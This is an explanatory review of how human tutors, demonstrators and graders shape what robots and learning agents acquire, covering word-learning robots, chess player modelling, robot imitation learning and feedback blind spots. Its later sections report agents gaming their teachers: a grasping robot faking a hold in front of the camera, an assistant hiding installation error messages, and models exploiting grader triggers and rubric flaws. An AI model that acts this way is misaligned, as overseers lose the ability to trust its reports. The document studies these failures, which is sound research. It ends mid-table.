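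Tutor 4A was one of the most successful. She said "red" 51 times, and the program counted the syllable *red* 27 times. It also counted *reds* ten times, because "red circle" runs together in speech. Her robot learned "red", "green" and "cross", along with three non-words, which Lyon and colleagues attribute to recognition errors combined with overgenerous praise. Without the praise, a misheard syllable would have remained an occasional part of the babble.

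Anyone who trains an agent by speech can separate these causes by keeping four records: a transcript of the tutor's speech, the recognizer's output, everything the agent says, and the time of each piece of praise.

| What the records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The tutor said a word but the recognizer's output lacks it | Recognition error, unusual pronunciation, or a tutor who talked during the robot's turn |
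| The output contains a syllable from two neighbouring words | The program does not know where words begin and end |
| The robot said a target word and no praise followed | The tutor missed it |
| Praise followed babble that contained no words | The tutor praises too freely |
| Praise followed a target word but the program stored something else | The rule for choosing the syllable |

A speech recognizer that handles a tutor's accent poorly will make the same mistakes in every session, so repeating the experiment with the same tutor would not be enough to tell those mistakes from the tutor's own habits. Playing the recordings through a second recognizer is a better check, because errors that disappear came from the first one.

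As in the maze experiment, each person taught only one agent, so the effect of chance is unknown. DeeChee babbled at random, so a tutor could praise "green" only if DeeChee happened to say it.

### Learning what words mean

In another ITALK study, *Robot learning of lexical semantics from sensorimotor interaction and the unrestricted speech* (2010), people showed a humanoid robot a series of shapes and talked about them freely. The robot associated their words with what it sensed of each shape, and could then use the words it had learned from that particular tutor when it saw the shapes again.

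The tutors also changed over the sessions. As they realized how little the robot could do, they increasingly talked to it as they would to a baby, according to Broz and colleagues. A robot's vocabulary therefore depends partly on how capable it seemed to its tutor. The same tutor could speak differently to two robots if one learned faster at the start.

Pooling the speech of several tutors can hide how much they differ. In another experiment, Saunders and colleagues had nine people teach an iCub about objects. *Robots Learning to Say ‘No’* (2018) reports that the tutors used 85 negative words in total, such as "no" and "don't". One woman used 60 of them, and three tutors used none. An average of about nine per tutor would describe hardly any of the tutors, and a robot's chance of learning "no" depended largely on who taught it.

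### Learning "no" from tutors who interpret or forbid

"No" is one of the first words that many children say, although it does not name anything they can see. One theory is that children learn it when adults put the child's feelings into words ("No, you don't like that"), and another is that they learn it when adults forbid them to do things. *Robots Learning to Say “No”* (Förster, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) compared the two theories using an iCub robot that had a simple mood.

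The program made the robot "like" some objects and "dislike" others. The robot smiled and reached for the ones it liked, and frowned and turned away from the ones it disliked. The program picked out the most strongly stressed word in each sentence the tutor spoke, judging stress by pitch, energy and length. It stored that word with the robot's mood and sensor readings at that moment. Later, when the robot was in a similar state, it said the word that best matched that state. The robot could not hear during a session, so the researchers processed the speech between sessions. Each tutor's robot had its own lexicon, which started empty.

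Ten tutors in an earlier experiment had taught this robot the names of shapes over five sessions of about five minutes each. They often commented on its mood when it frowned. In the new experiment, ten other tutors taught it in the same way, but in the first three sessions they also had to stop the robot from touching two or three of the five objects. The researchers showed them how to push its arm back, and pushing it immediately put the robot in a bad mood. The last two sessions had no forbidden objects, so the researchers could compare the two groups' robots under the same conditions.

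The robots did worse than in the earlier experiment, although the researchers had expected forbidding to help. In the last two sessions, 30 percent of the robots' 136 negative utterances fitted the situation, compared with 68 percent of 84 in the earlier experiment. Every prohibition contained a negative word, and the tutors stressed that word in 61 percent of their prohibitions, compared with 38 percent of their comments on the robot's mood.

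Förster and colleagues blame the timing. The robot can connect "no" with a bad mood only if it is in a bad mood when the tutor says the word. By their count, tutors spoke 46 percent of their prohibitions without pushing the robot's arm, 12 percent before pushing it, and only 18 percent while holding it back. Many moved the forbidden object out of reach instead. A toddler would probably find this frustrating, but the robot's program didn't register failure to reach a goal, so its mood stayed good. The program then stored "no" together with a good mood, and the robot could later say it about an object it liked. By contrast, the robot was in a bad mood about two-thirds of the time when tutors commented on its mood.

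Because so many tutors forbade things this way, replacing one with another from the same group would probably not have solved the problem. The researchers suggest changing the robot instead, by giving it goals and making it frustrated when someone keeps it from reaching them.

The comparison has weaknesses. The two groups consisted of different people, and the tutors who had to forbid things had less time to comment on the robot's mood. Judging whether a "no" fits is also difficult. Agreement between two coders was only 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though neither coder was consistently more lenient.

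### Differences between individual tutors

The 2018 preprint also gives results for each tutor. The table shows seven of the 20, with totals over all five sessions.

| Tutor | Had to forbid? | Words spoken | Negative utterances by tutor | Negative utterances by robot | Share that fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P06 | No | 2,952 | 69 | 0 | – |
| P09 | No | 2,321 | 86 | 39 | 92% |
| P10 | No | 308 | 10 | 0 | – |
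| P12 | No | 976 | 62 | 36 | 56% |
| P13 | Yes | 2,589 | 73 | 5 | 0% |
| P17 | Yes | 1,168 | 70 | 52 | 46% |
| P21 | Yes | 1,689 | 92 | 56 | 61% |

P10 hardly spoke, so it is unsurprising that P10's robot never said "no". But P06 and P17 made almost the same number of negative utterances, and one of their robots never used a negative word while the other did so 52 times. Each robot said only the word that best matched its current state, so it could have a negative word in its lexicon without saying it. How often a teacher does something is therefore a poor predictor of whether the agent will do it.

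The explanation based on timing also fits the groups better than the individuals. P17 spoke 14 of 31 prohibitions while holding the robot's arm, and P13 spoke 11 of 22, but P21 did so only 3 times in 42. Yet in the last two sessions, 61 percent of the negative utterances by P21's robot fitted the situation, compared with 27 percent for P17's and none of the five by P13's. P21 may have made up for the badly timed prohibitions by asking the robot 20 negative questions about its mood, such as whether it disliked something. The robot was in a bad mood during 15 of them. With so few robots and such low agreement between coders, these differences could also be due to chance.

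An agent can also pick up a habit that its teacher does not have, so looking only for copied behaviour can miss the teacher's influence. In the earlier experiment, the coders classified 20 of the robots' utterances as negative commands. All 20 came from the robot taught by P09, who never gave a negative command. This may be because the robot could say only one word at a time. If a tutor stresses "don't" in "you don't like it", a robot that repeats only that word will sound as if it is giving an order.

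One tutor, P12, tried to outwit the program and "win the teaching game". He had a theory about how it learned, and ignored the instruction to talk as if to a small child. The number of different words he used fell from 114 in the first session to 22 in the third. His robot's results were unremarkable, but his case shows that a tutor's speech may reflect a guess about how the machine works as well as a personal way of talking. Interviewing tutors after the last session is an easy way to learn whether they made such a guess.

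### What a second tutor would change

In both the DeeChee and the negation experiments, each robot had only one tutor. The researchers did not test whether a tutor's influence would survive if someone else took over without a reset, but the way the programs work gives some idea of what would happen.

If a second tutor took over teaching DeeChee, the first tutor's speech would gradually lose its influence, but a single "well done" from the first tutor would keep some of its effect indefinitely. Suppose the first tutor calls the crescent shape a "smile" and the second calls it a "moon", and both say their word equally often. The two words have equal counts once the second tutor has taught for as long as the first, and "smile" falls to a tenth of their combined count after nine times as long. But if the first tutor praised "smile", it is also in the lexicon, and the program never removes words.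 As the only stored word, it is one of five options each time the robot chooses a syllable. If the second tutor's praise adds four more words, it is still one of nine.

The negation robot also kept its old examples. If the first tutor left 30 examples of "no" linked to a good mood and 10 linked to a bad one, the second tutor would have to add more than 20 well-timed examples before most of them correctly linked the word to a bad mood.

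These calculations apply to very small systems. The DeeChee robots learned an average of less than one target word each in eight minutes of teaching, and the negation robots had about 25 minutes with their tutors. An agent that forgets old examples, or gives more weight to recent ones, could lose a first tutor's influence much faster. Researchers could measure this by training two robots with different tutors, swapping the tutors without resetting the robots, and counting how often each robot still used its first tutor's names for the shapes.

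## Copying one demonstrator

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, adjusts an agent's policy until it predicts a demonstrator's recorded actions as closely as possible. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies*, give the usual measure of error:

error = ‖π(oₜ) − aₜ‖²

Here oₜ is what the robot observes at time t, aₜ is what the demonstrator did, and π(oₜ) is what the policy would do.

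The formula contains no term for success at the task. Suppose a demonstrator always moves the robot's hand past a cup on the left, 10 centimetres from the cup's centre, although either side would do. A policy that passes 10 centimetres to the right completes the task just as well, but its error is 20² = 400, while one that passes 12 centimetres to the left has an error of 2² = 4. Likewise, if the demonstrator grips too hard, a policy that grips correctly has a larger error than one that copies the fault.

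A cloned agent gets the lowest possible error by reproducing the demonstrator's average action in each situation. Averaging removes the noise but not the habits, so the agent can be steadier than the demonstrator without having a better method.

### Chess players as demonstrators

Chess provides the best measurements of how closely such a copy matches a person, because websites store billions of games and chess engines can grade every move. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) started from Maia, a program that predicts the moves of typical human players at a given skill level. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Maia for each of 400 amateurs who had played at least 20,000 games on the website Lichess. They trained each copy on 80 percent of the player's games and tested it on games they had held back.

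The personal models predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points better on average than the best standard version of Maia, which predicted about 52 percent of moves correctly. The test left out the first five moves by each side, which players often repeat from game to game. The personal models were also more accurate late in the game, when almost none of the positions had occurred in the training data, so they had learned more than familiar positions.

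They did better on moves of every quality, from the best available to serious blunders. Cloning treats a player's blunder as the right answer, so a good copy makes the same kinds of mistakes as the player.

The researchers then ran all 400 models on 100 games by one player and picked the model that predicted the most moves correctly. It belonged to the right player 98.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent for guessing. These players' mistakes were at least as distinctive as the rest of their play. When the researchers used only blunders, defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percent, they picked the right player's model 98.9 percent of the time.

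Openings carry much of the information when there are few games, as the percentages of correct identifications show.

| Games by the player | All moves | Without the first 5 moves by each side | Without the first 15 moves by each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

A small lead on each move is enough for this. Suppose a model predicts 55 percent of its own player's moves and 50 percent of another player's. A single move is almost useless for telling the two players apart. But 100 games contain about 4,000 moves by each player, so the right model makes about 2,200 correct predictions and a wrong one about 2,000, while chance typically shifts each total by only about 30. (Identification can also serve as a general test of whether an agent carries its teacher's habits.)

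The personal models paid for this by becoming worse than Maia at predicting anyone else.

These players were competing against other people, not teaching, and never responded to a model. The results show how much cloning can extract about a person from records. In interactive training, demonstrators may slow down, avoid risky moves or adapt to the learner, and the agent would then copy that behaviour instead.

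### How many games a copy needs

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained models for people who had played less. The table shows the percentage of moves predicted correctly.

| Games by the player | Best standard Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7 | 49.7 |
| 5,000 | 53.2 | 55.0 |
| 10,000 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| 20,000 | 52.4 | 56.4 |
| 40,000 | 52.8 | 58.0 |

With 1,000 games, fine-tuning made the predictions worse, probably because the model learned accidents of a small sample. Fewer than 1 percent of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, according to Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*. Their own method, Maia4All, needs as few as 20:

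1. Train a model on "prototype" players who have long records, with up to about 2,500 games each. The model represents each player by a short list of numbers.
2. Find the prototypes whose play most resembles the new player's.
3. Start the new player's list as a weighted average of those prototypes' lists.
4. Adjust only that list to fit the new player's games.

With 20 games, Maia4All predicted 53.2 percent of moves, compared with 51.3 percent for the standard Maia. Using 500 games instead of 20 added only another 0.4 points. The older method achieved about the same 1.9-point gain with 5,000 games and more than twice that with 20,000 or more, but this comparison is rough because the two studies tested different players.

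Maia4All can model a player from 20 games only because it has learned from many thousands of games by other people. It first models a new player largely by their resemblance to players it has trained on, called prototypes, so it would presumably be slow to pick up a habit that no prototype has. Its matching program identified the right player out of 1,100 from about 20 games 89 percent of the time, but the candidates were the prototypes it had trained on.

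The strongest players have been harder to copy. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, fitted a model to each of 16 champions and raised the share of correctly predicted moves only from 45.0 to 45.5 percent. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, fine-tuned a whole model for each of ten grandmasters and gained an average of 2 points. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, compared models of eight elite players and found that each player's own model fitted their moves better than the other seven did. But a player's own model raised the typical probability of their actual move by less than 1 percent compared with a general model of elite play.

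One likely reason is that the best players often agree on the best move, which leaves less room for individual style. Hanna left the main model unchanged and trained only small additions to it, as did Sogliuzzo and colleagues. This may also have limited how much their models could learn about each player.

How closely a model appears to copy a player can also depend on how similarity is measured. When Sogliuzzo and colleagues made their models look ahead before moving, the share of moves that exactly matched the champions' fell to 26.3 percent, but the overall pattern of moves became more like theirs. The researchers warn that part of this improvement may come from how their measure smooths the data.

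### One skilled robot operator against six of mixed skill

A chess model may be meant to copy a weak player, but a robot is supposed to complete a task, so researchers need to know whose demonstrations make it succeed. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of dataset in the robomimic collection. For one kind, a single experienced operator steered a simulated robot through 200 demonstrations of a task. For the other, six operators gave 50 demonstrations each, 300 in total. Two were experienced, two were adequate and two were inexperienced.

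On the easiest task, lifting a cube, all but one of the algorithms succeeded every time with either dataset. The table gives success rates on three harder tasks, first with the single operator's data and then with the six operators' data.

| Algorithm | Put a can in a bin | Put a square nut on a peg | Pass a hammer between two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behavioural cloning (BC) | 95% / 86% | 79% / 53% | 17% / 11% |
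| Cloning with a memory of recent steps (BC-RNN) | 100% / 100% | 84% / 78% | 71% / 65% |
| Cloning with intermediate goals (HBC) | 100% / 91% | 83% / 61% | 49% / 14% |
| Intermediate goals plus learning from reward (IRIS) | 100% / 93% | 79% / 53% | 41% / 11% |
| Reinforcement learning from records (BCQ) | 89% / 63% | 50% / 14% | 7% / 3% |
| Reinforcement learning from records (CQL) | 38% / 22% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |

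The single operator's data was never worse, even though it had 100 fewer demonstrations. These robots received the exact positions of the objects. When they used camera images instead, the gap for cloning with memory on the hammer task grew from 6 points to 30.

The two datasets differ in the demonstrators' skill as well as their number, so the table cannot show which difference caused the gap. Skill clearly matters, since on the nut task cloning with memory succeeded 66 percent of the time with 100 demonstrations by the two experienced operators and 39 percent with 100 by the two inexperienced ones. Combining these two sets raised the success rate of cloning with memory to 73 percent but lowered that of plain cloning from 59 to 47 percent.

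Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, came closer to isolating the effect of a change of operator. They trained a policy for the nut task on 50 demonstrations by the skilled operator, and it succeeded 39 percent of the time. They then added another operator's set or more from the same person:

| Added demonstrations | Success rate |
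|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| From the same operator | 54% |
| From the other experienced operator | 40% |
| From one adequate operator | 37% |
| From the other adequate operator | 27% |

More data from the same person helped far more than data from another experienced person, which added almost nothing. With only one person in each row, a small difference in skill between the two experienced operators could explain part of that gap. In a task of putting a hammer in a drawer, adding only five demonstrations by one new operator to 25 existing ones cut the success rate from 25 percent to 4 percent.

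### How two good methods can make one bad policy

Return to the cup, and suppose it is 12 centimetres wide. One operator passes it 10 centimetres to the left and another 10 centimetres to the right. The left-hand route makes up 70 percent of the demonstrations. A policy that must predict a single path has these average errors:

| Path | Average squared error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm to the left | 0.3 × 20² = 120 | Passes the cup |
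| 4 cm to the left | 0.7 × 6² + 0.3 × 14² = 84 | Hits the cup |
| 10 cm to the right | 0.7 × 20² = 280 | Passes the cup |

The path with the lowest error is the average of the two routes, and it runs into the cup even though both operators were competent and neither demonstrated a collision.

A policy can also mix methods over time. In a real-robot task from Gandhi and colleagues, the first operator slid a fried egg onto a plate by tilting the pan forward, while some new demonstrators tilted it sideways. One policy trained on both methods moved the pan sideways and forward, and failed. Cloning with memory probably works better here because the robot's recent movements show which method it has begun.

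A single operator can cause the same trouble by switching methods, but is less likely to. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* points out that consistency helps only if the robot can observe the cues the operator acts on. More data does not reliably fix the problem either. In the simulations of *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), success often did not rise steadily with the number of demonstrations, and it sometimes fell. The paper suggests that the extra variety in larger datasets does not necessarily help.

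### Policies that keep methods apart

One remedy is a policy that can represent several good actions instead of their average. A diffusion policy, for example, starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into one plausible movement, so different starting numbers can lead to different methods. The repeated steps make it slow. Qi and colleagues' Choice Policy is faster because it proposes several movements at once and scores each one. Training changes only the proposal closest to the demonstrator's action, so one proposal can specialize in passing on the left and another in passing on the right. The robot carries out the highest-scoring proposal. The Choice Policy worked better than a diffusion policy or ordinary cloning on two tasks with humanoid robots, loading a dishwasher and wiping a whiteboard.

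The score predicts how close a movement is to what the demonstrator would have done. The policy avoids hitting the cup but still copies each demonstrator's habits.

Such policies may also need more data than a new demonstrator provides. Gandhi and colleagues tested a model designed to represent two operators' methods separately. On a task with a round nut, it succeeded 8 percent of the time when trained on the first operator's data, and 5 percent after they added ten demonstrations by the least compatible new operator.

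A chess experiment tested more cleanly whether sorting data by person helps. Frisoni and colleagues combined five small models, each trained on one grandmaster, with a program that selects two of them for each move. They built other versions the same way but divided the same kind of data among the models at random. The version sorted by player did better against a standard chess engine at every level they tested. It also beat a single model trained on all the grandmasters' games.

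### Asking new demonstrators to match the first

Gandhi and colleagues also tried to prevent the conflict while people were still recording. They trained five policies on the first operator's demonstrations. When a new person demonstrates, the program checks each action in two ways. If the five policies disagree about what to do, the situation is unfamiliar and any action is acceptable. If they agree, the program compares their prediction with what the person did:

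compatibility = 1 − min(squared difference / λ, 1)

The constant λ sets how large a difference the program tolerates. With λ = 0.4, a squared difference of 0.1 gives a compatibility of 0.75, and one of 0.4 or more gives 0.

The procedure for a new demonstrator is as follows:

1. Let the person practise, then show them five examples of the first operator's method.
2. While they demonstrate, show a green light for compatible actions and a red one for incompatible actions.
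3. Reject the demonstration if actions with a compatibility of 0 exceed 5 percent of its length.
4. After a rejection, show the three worst stretches beside similar moments from the first operator's recordings.

| Task | First operator's data only | With unprompted newcomers | With prompted newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut on a peg (simulated) | 13% | 10% | 16% |
| Hammer in a drawer (simulated) | 25% | 21% | 32% |
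| Egg onto a plate (real robot) | 60% | 30% | 85% |

The round-nut result is the fairest comparison, because the researchers randomly assigned 16 people to the two conditions. The other two tasks had four participants each, who all gave demonstrations without prompting before giving them with prompting, so practice could account for some of their improvement.

Prompting later operators strengthens the first operator's influence, because they have to learn that person's style. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of someone who pours the cereal before the milk. If that person were the first operator, the program would steer every later operator towards cereal first, whatever they preferred. This is harmless if the order is arbitrary, but if the first operator has a bad habit, the program will mark better demonstrations as errors.

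### Filtering demonstrations by the robot's own results

People cannot always tell which demonstrations a robot will be able to copy. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, let the robot's successes and failures decide. Their method, Demo-SCORE, has five steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Let the robot attempt the task at several stages of training, and record which attempts succeed.
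3. Train a classifier to tell situations in successful attempts from situations in failed ones, and check it on attempts from a different stage of training.
4. Use the classifier to score every demonstration, and discard those with low scores.
5. Train again on the rest.

On a simulated peg task, this raised the average success rate from 80 to 94 percent. Ten attempts at most of the stages were enough to reach 92 percent. On four tasks with a real robot, the average gain was almost 30 points. When the task was picking up a marker pen, the method discarded demonstrations in which the person held the edge of the cap, a grip that had worked for the person but not for the robot.

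The simulated data came from one human plus scripts, or from scripts alone, so these gains do not show how well the method separates human operators. In a harder test, which used 124 crowdsourced demonstrations and 100 by experts, the robot had to fill a cup with jellybeans and deliver it. The rate of full success rose from 0 to 20 percent.

Demo-SCORE is the only one of these remedies that evaluates a method by its result instead of its similarity to a demonstrator. It can remove habits that make the robot fail, but it doesn't target those that leave the success rate unchanged. Removing bad methods also removes some situations from the training data. Chen, Lessing and colleagues therefore recommend it for the final stage of training, not for earlier stages where broad experience is useful.

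Another approach edits the recordings instead of discarding them. *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization* (2026) selects moments from each demonstration based on how the robot moves, instead of keeping every third frame as usual. Its experiments include a dataset from three operators with different styles. The method needs careful settings. When the settings left out acceleration, it cut the grasp from "descend, grasp, lift" because the hand hardly changes position while it closes.

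### Corrections from three operators

Skilled demonstrators rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it. A robot trained to copy them makes small errors that lead it into unfamiliar situations, where it makes larger ones. In *I3L*, an operator watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail. The system then retrains the robot on the original demonstrations and the operator's corrections. Across eight tasks, the average success rate was 26 percent at first. Adding 100 demonstrations raised it by 33 points, while adding 100 episodes of supervised practice instead raised it by 68 points.

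The robot's success depends on which parts of the practice it copies. In a simulated task of moving strawberries, it succeeded 93 percent of the time when trained on the original demonstrations and only the corrections from practice, but 11 percent of the time when trained on everything, including its own mistakes.

The mug-hanging study tested this procedure with three operators, who each supervised 25 episodes in each of three rounds, 225 in total. *I3L* reports the operators' share of the work cumulatively, which makes it harder to see how much the share changed between rounds. The last column of the table gives an estimate of the share in the later rounds, assuming all rounds were about equally long.

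| Operator | Share in round 1 | Share over all three rounds | Estimated share in rounds 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.1% | 11.8% | 10% |
| B | 34.6% | 19.9% | 13% |
| C | 16.4% | 14.7% | 14% |

Operator B seems to have been close to the others after the first round, which suggests that a large difference between teachers in the first session may not last.

A test with three operators can show that the procedure does not depend on one particular expert, but not how much operators in general differ, or whether differences come from experience or personal style. The decline in all three operators' shares is weak evidence by itself, because if increases and decreases were equally likely, all three would fall one time in eight. The decline also does not prove that the robots improved, since operators may have become more tolerant of clumsy behaviour. Researchers could check by letting each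 operator's final robot work unsupervised and then having the operators supervise one another's robots, but the mug-hanging study included neither test.

### Consistent methods and varied situations

Choosing between consistency and variety is easier if method and situation are considered separately. *OneDemo* (2026) keeps the method nearly constant and varies the situation. It starts from a single demonstration, uses reinforcement learning to adapt it to many arrangements of the objects, and records the successful attempts as new demonstrations. Across nine simulated tasks, policies cloned from these recordings succeeded 99.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 76.3 percent for policies cloned from equally large datasets made by an earlier generator. The paper proposes that consistent behaviour and broad coverage of situations together explain the result, but it did not test the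 two separately.

If the budget is small and the task has one good method, a sensible plan is to have one skilled operator demonstrate that method from many starting positions and then correct the robot where it fails. If several people share the work, they should agree on the method before recording. Before adding a new person's data, it is worth training the policy with and without it and comparing the results from the same starting positions.

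Some tasks need more than one method. A robot that has only seen people move past the cup on the left has no example to copy when a wall blocks that side. For such tasks, operators should demonstrate each method often enough for the robot to learn it, and the policy must be able to keep the methods distinct. A second operator is useful if they know a method that the first does not, but one operator who knows both can deliberately demonstrate each.

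## Mistakes the teacher cannot see or does not check

If a demonstrator always passes the cup on the left, every recording shows that route, and the agent can pick up the habit from them. Blind spots do harm in a different way, because the teacher leaves out a signal the agent needs. If an action gets the same score whether or not it breaks something, the feedback doesn't teach the agent to avoid breaking things.

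An agent that only copies demonstrations may never make a mistake its teacher would miss, because the teacher doesn't make it either, but an agent that learns from scores or comparisons can find it by chance. Suppose a teacher gives a robot 8 points for a clear table and 1 more for speed, but can't see the floor behind the table. Sweeping the cutlery onto that floor is fast enough to earn 9 points, while clearing the table carefully earns 8. Training therefore pushes the robot towards sweeping, which the teacher has never done and would never knowingly approve.

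A teacher can miss a mistake because they lack information, because they use a shortcut to judge, or because the situation where it happens never comes up. The remedy depends on which of these is the cause.

### When the teacher lacks information

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes agents that learned from a reward model fitted to one person's choices between pairs of short clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour.

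In a grasping task, a robot trained with this method put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. People saw a flat picture and could not judge depth, so they would have kept rewarding the trick in further comparisons through the same camera. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a theory of such failures. Let s be what really happened and o what the person saw of it. The person forms a belief B about what happened and tends to prefer the clip with the higher expected value:

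V(o) = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

probability of preferring o to o′ = σ(β × (V(o) − V(o′)))

G(s) is the true value of what happened, σ converts any number into a probability, and β sets how reliably the person picks the option that seems better. A training program built on the assumption that the person sees everything learns V instead of G, and so trains the agent to make its work look good.

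In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the person reads only the log. If the assistant installs normally, a failure leaves an error message, but the assistant can also suppress error messages. A person who sees no message wonders whether the assistant skipped the installation, which is worth 0, or hid a failure. The values in the table are invented.

| Outcome | True value | How it looks to a person who suspects hiding 10% of the time | How it looks to a person who suspects hiding 90% of the time |
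|---|---|---|---|
| Successful installation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Failure with an error message | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Failure with the message hidden | −6 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

If half of all attempts succeed, installing normally is worth 0.5 on average and hiding errors is worth 0. But hiding errors seems worth 2.7 to the trusting person, so the agent learns to do it, while it seems worth only 0.3 to the suspicious person, so the agent learns to install normally. With these values, the agent switches from hiding errors to installing normally when the person suspects hiding about 83 percent of the time.

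A suspicious person can also teach the assistant bad habits. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, and the person doesn't want to read long logs. If the person takes silence as a sign of skipped work, they teach the assistant to produce the logs anyway. Lang and colleagues studied training on such feedback when the same event always looks the same to the person. They prove that if the training favours a policy that is not truly the best, that policy leads the person to overrate its work more than the best policy would, sacrifices real value to avoid being underrated, or both.

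They also tested a program that accounts for what the person can see. It chose the best policy in three of four toy cases, while the ordinary method did so in none. In the fourth case, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons could reveal how much the person minded the suppression. They also gave the program the simulated person's exact beliefs, and nobody knows a real teacher's beliefs that precisely.

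### When the teacher judges by a shortcut

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Paid labellers saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. After 60,000 such choices, the models copied 71 percent of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98 percent of those in their news summaries straight from the source.

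The labellers had the full text, so they did not lack information. Their instructions were to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Confirming that a sentence appears in the source is much quicker than checking a paraphrase, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers relied on this quicker check.

Copying did have an advantage in accuracy. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying models accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But accuracy alone doesn't explain why labellers preferred the copying models' summaries to the human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit and 84 percent for news. A program that just copied the first three sentences did even better than the trained models. The shortcut is still an inference, because nobody recorded how the labellers checked.

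The researchers also measured how often two people picked the same option out of four, for example when choosing the happiest continuation of a story.

| Pair | Happiest continuation | Best Reddit summary |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text mistakenly gives the rates for two labellers as the rates between researchers and labellers.

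On summaries, labellers agreed with one another more than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a shortcut. But the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and on story continuations they agreed more with the researchers. The test also used only summaries from the original model, which copied much less than the trained one. An agreement test before training can miss a shortcut that matters only after the agent has learned to exploit it.

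Later work on shortcuts is disputed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied people who had ten minutes to check a program. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on human judgments.) In a pilot study, people ran an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests. After this training, people approved the model's programs 14 percentage points more often, although correctness had barely improved. They approved wrong programs 18 percentage points more often.

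However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code, which they say made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claim. They call their own evidence partial, so the question is still open, but the original percentages don't reliably show how much ordinary training misleads people.

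### Which evaluation errors agents learn

The best recent evidence comes from automatic graders, programs or language models that score answers in place of a person. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of these graders' mistakes and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it happens.

Random errors weaken a grader's signal, as misclicks weaken a teacher's. If a grader accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of correct ones, the useful signal shrinks by the factor

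J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A grader that accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of correct ones leaves 70 percent of the training signal. In one experiment, a grader gave reversed verdicts on 40 percent of the questions, and a model still improved from 5 to 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent under a correct grader. But another model collapsed when 30 percent of the verdicts were wrong.

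Grading errors are far more dangerous when the model can trigger them. In a set of arithmetic tasks, researchers made the grader accept any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with this grader solved 0.6 percent of the problems, compared with 85.6 percent for a model trained with a correct grader. The damage depends on how much reward the trick brings and how often the model happens to use it at the start of training. Models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. That is a hopeful sign for teachers who can only make spot checks, but the experiment did not include human teachers.

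Exploitation can also grow during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often a more reliable panel disagreed when a model's grader marked a criterion as newly satisfied. With a weaker grader and medical questions, the panel disagreed about 39 percent of the time at first and about 64 percent by the end. The pattern was the same for models of three sizes. A stronger grader reduced the problem but did not remove it. A clean result early in training is therefore weak evidence about the final agent, and the checks have to continue.

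*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests that models readily pick up consistent errors because a simple rule such as "agree with the user" can account for many of an evaluator's judgments. Such a rule is easier to learn than the separate facts that would justify each judgment. The paper proposes describing the evaluator to the model during training, then describing an ideal evaluator when people use the model.

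### When the situation never comes up

Because skilled demonstrators rarely get into trouble, their recordings can also leave an agent unaware of dangers. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with simulated teachers and two video games. (They use "blind spot" for a situation in which the agent doesn't recognize that its action is dangerous.)

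In one game, the agent had learned to catch falling fruit. The researchers then added bad fruit on the right side of the screen, and the agent lost 100 points if it stood directly under one. Only the teacher could tell good fruit from bad. When the teacher demonstrated, it moved away from bad fruit early, so the recordings didn't show what to do close to one. When the agent played and the teacher corrected it, the agent headed for the bad fruit, and the teacher had to step in when the agent was already close.

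The researchers used the feedback to train a classifier that predicts where the agent will make a serious mistake. The table shows its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed dangers and false alarms. The teacher here was lenient, objecting only to serious mistakes.

| How the teacher gave feedback | Situations in the feedback | New situations |
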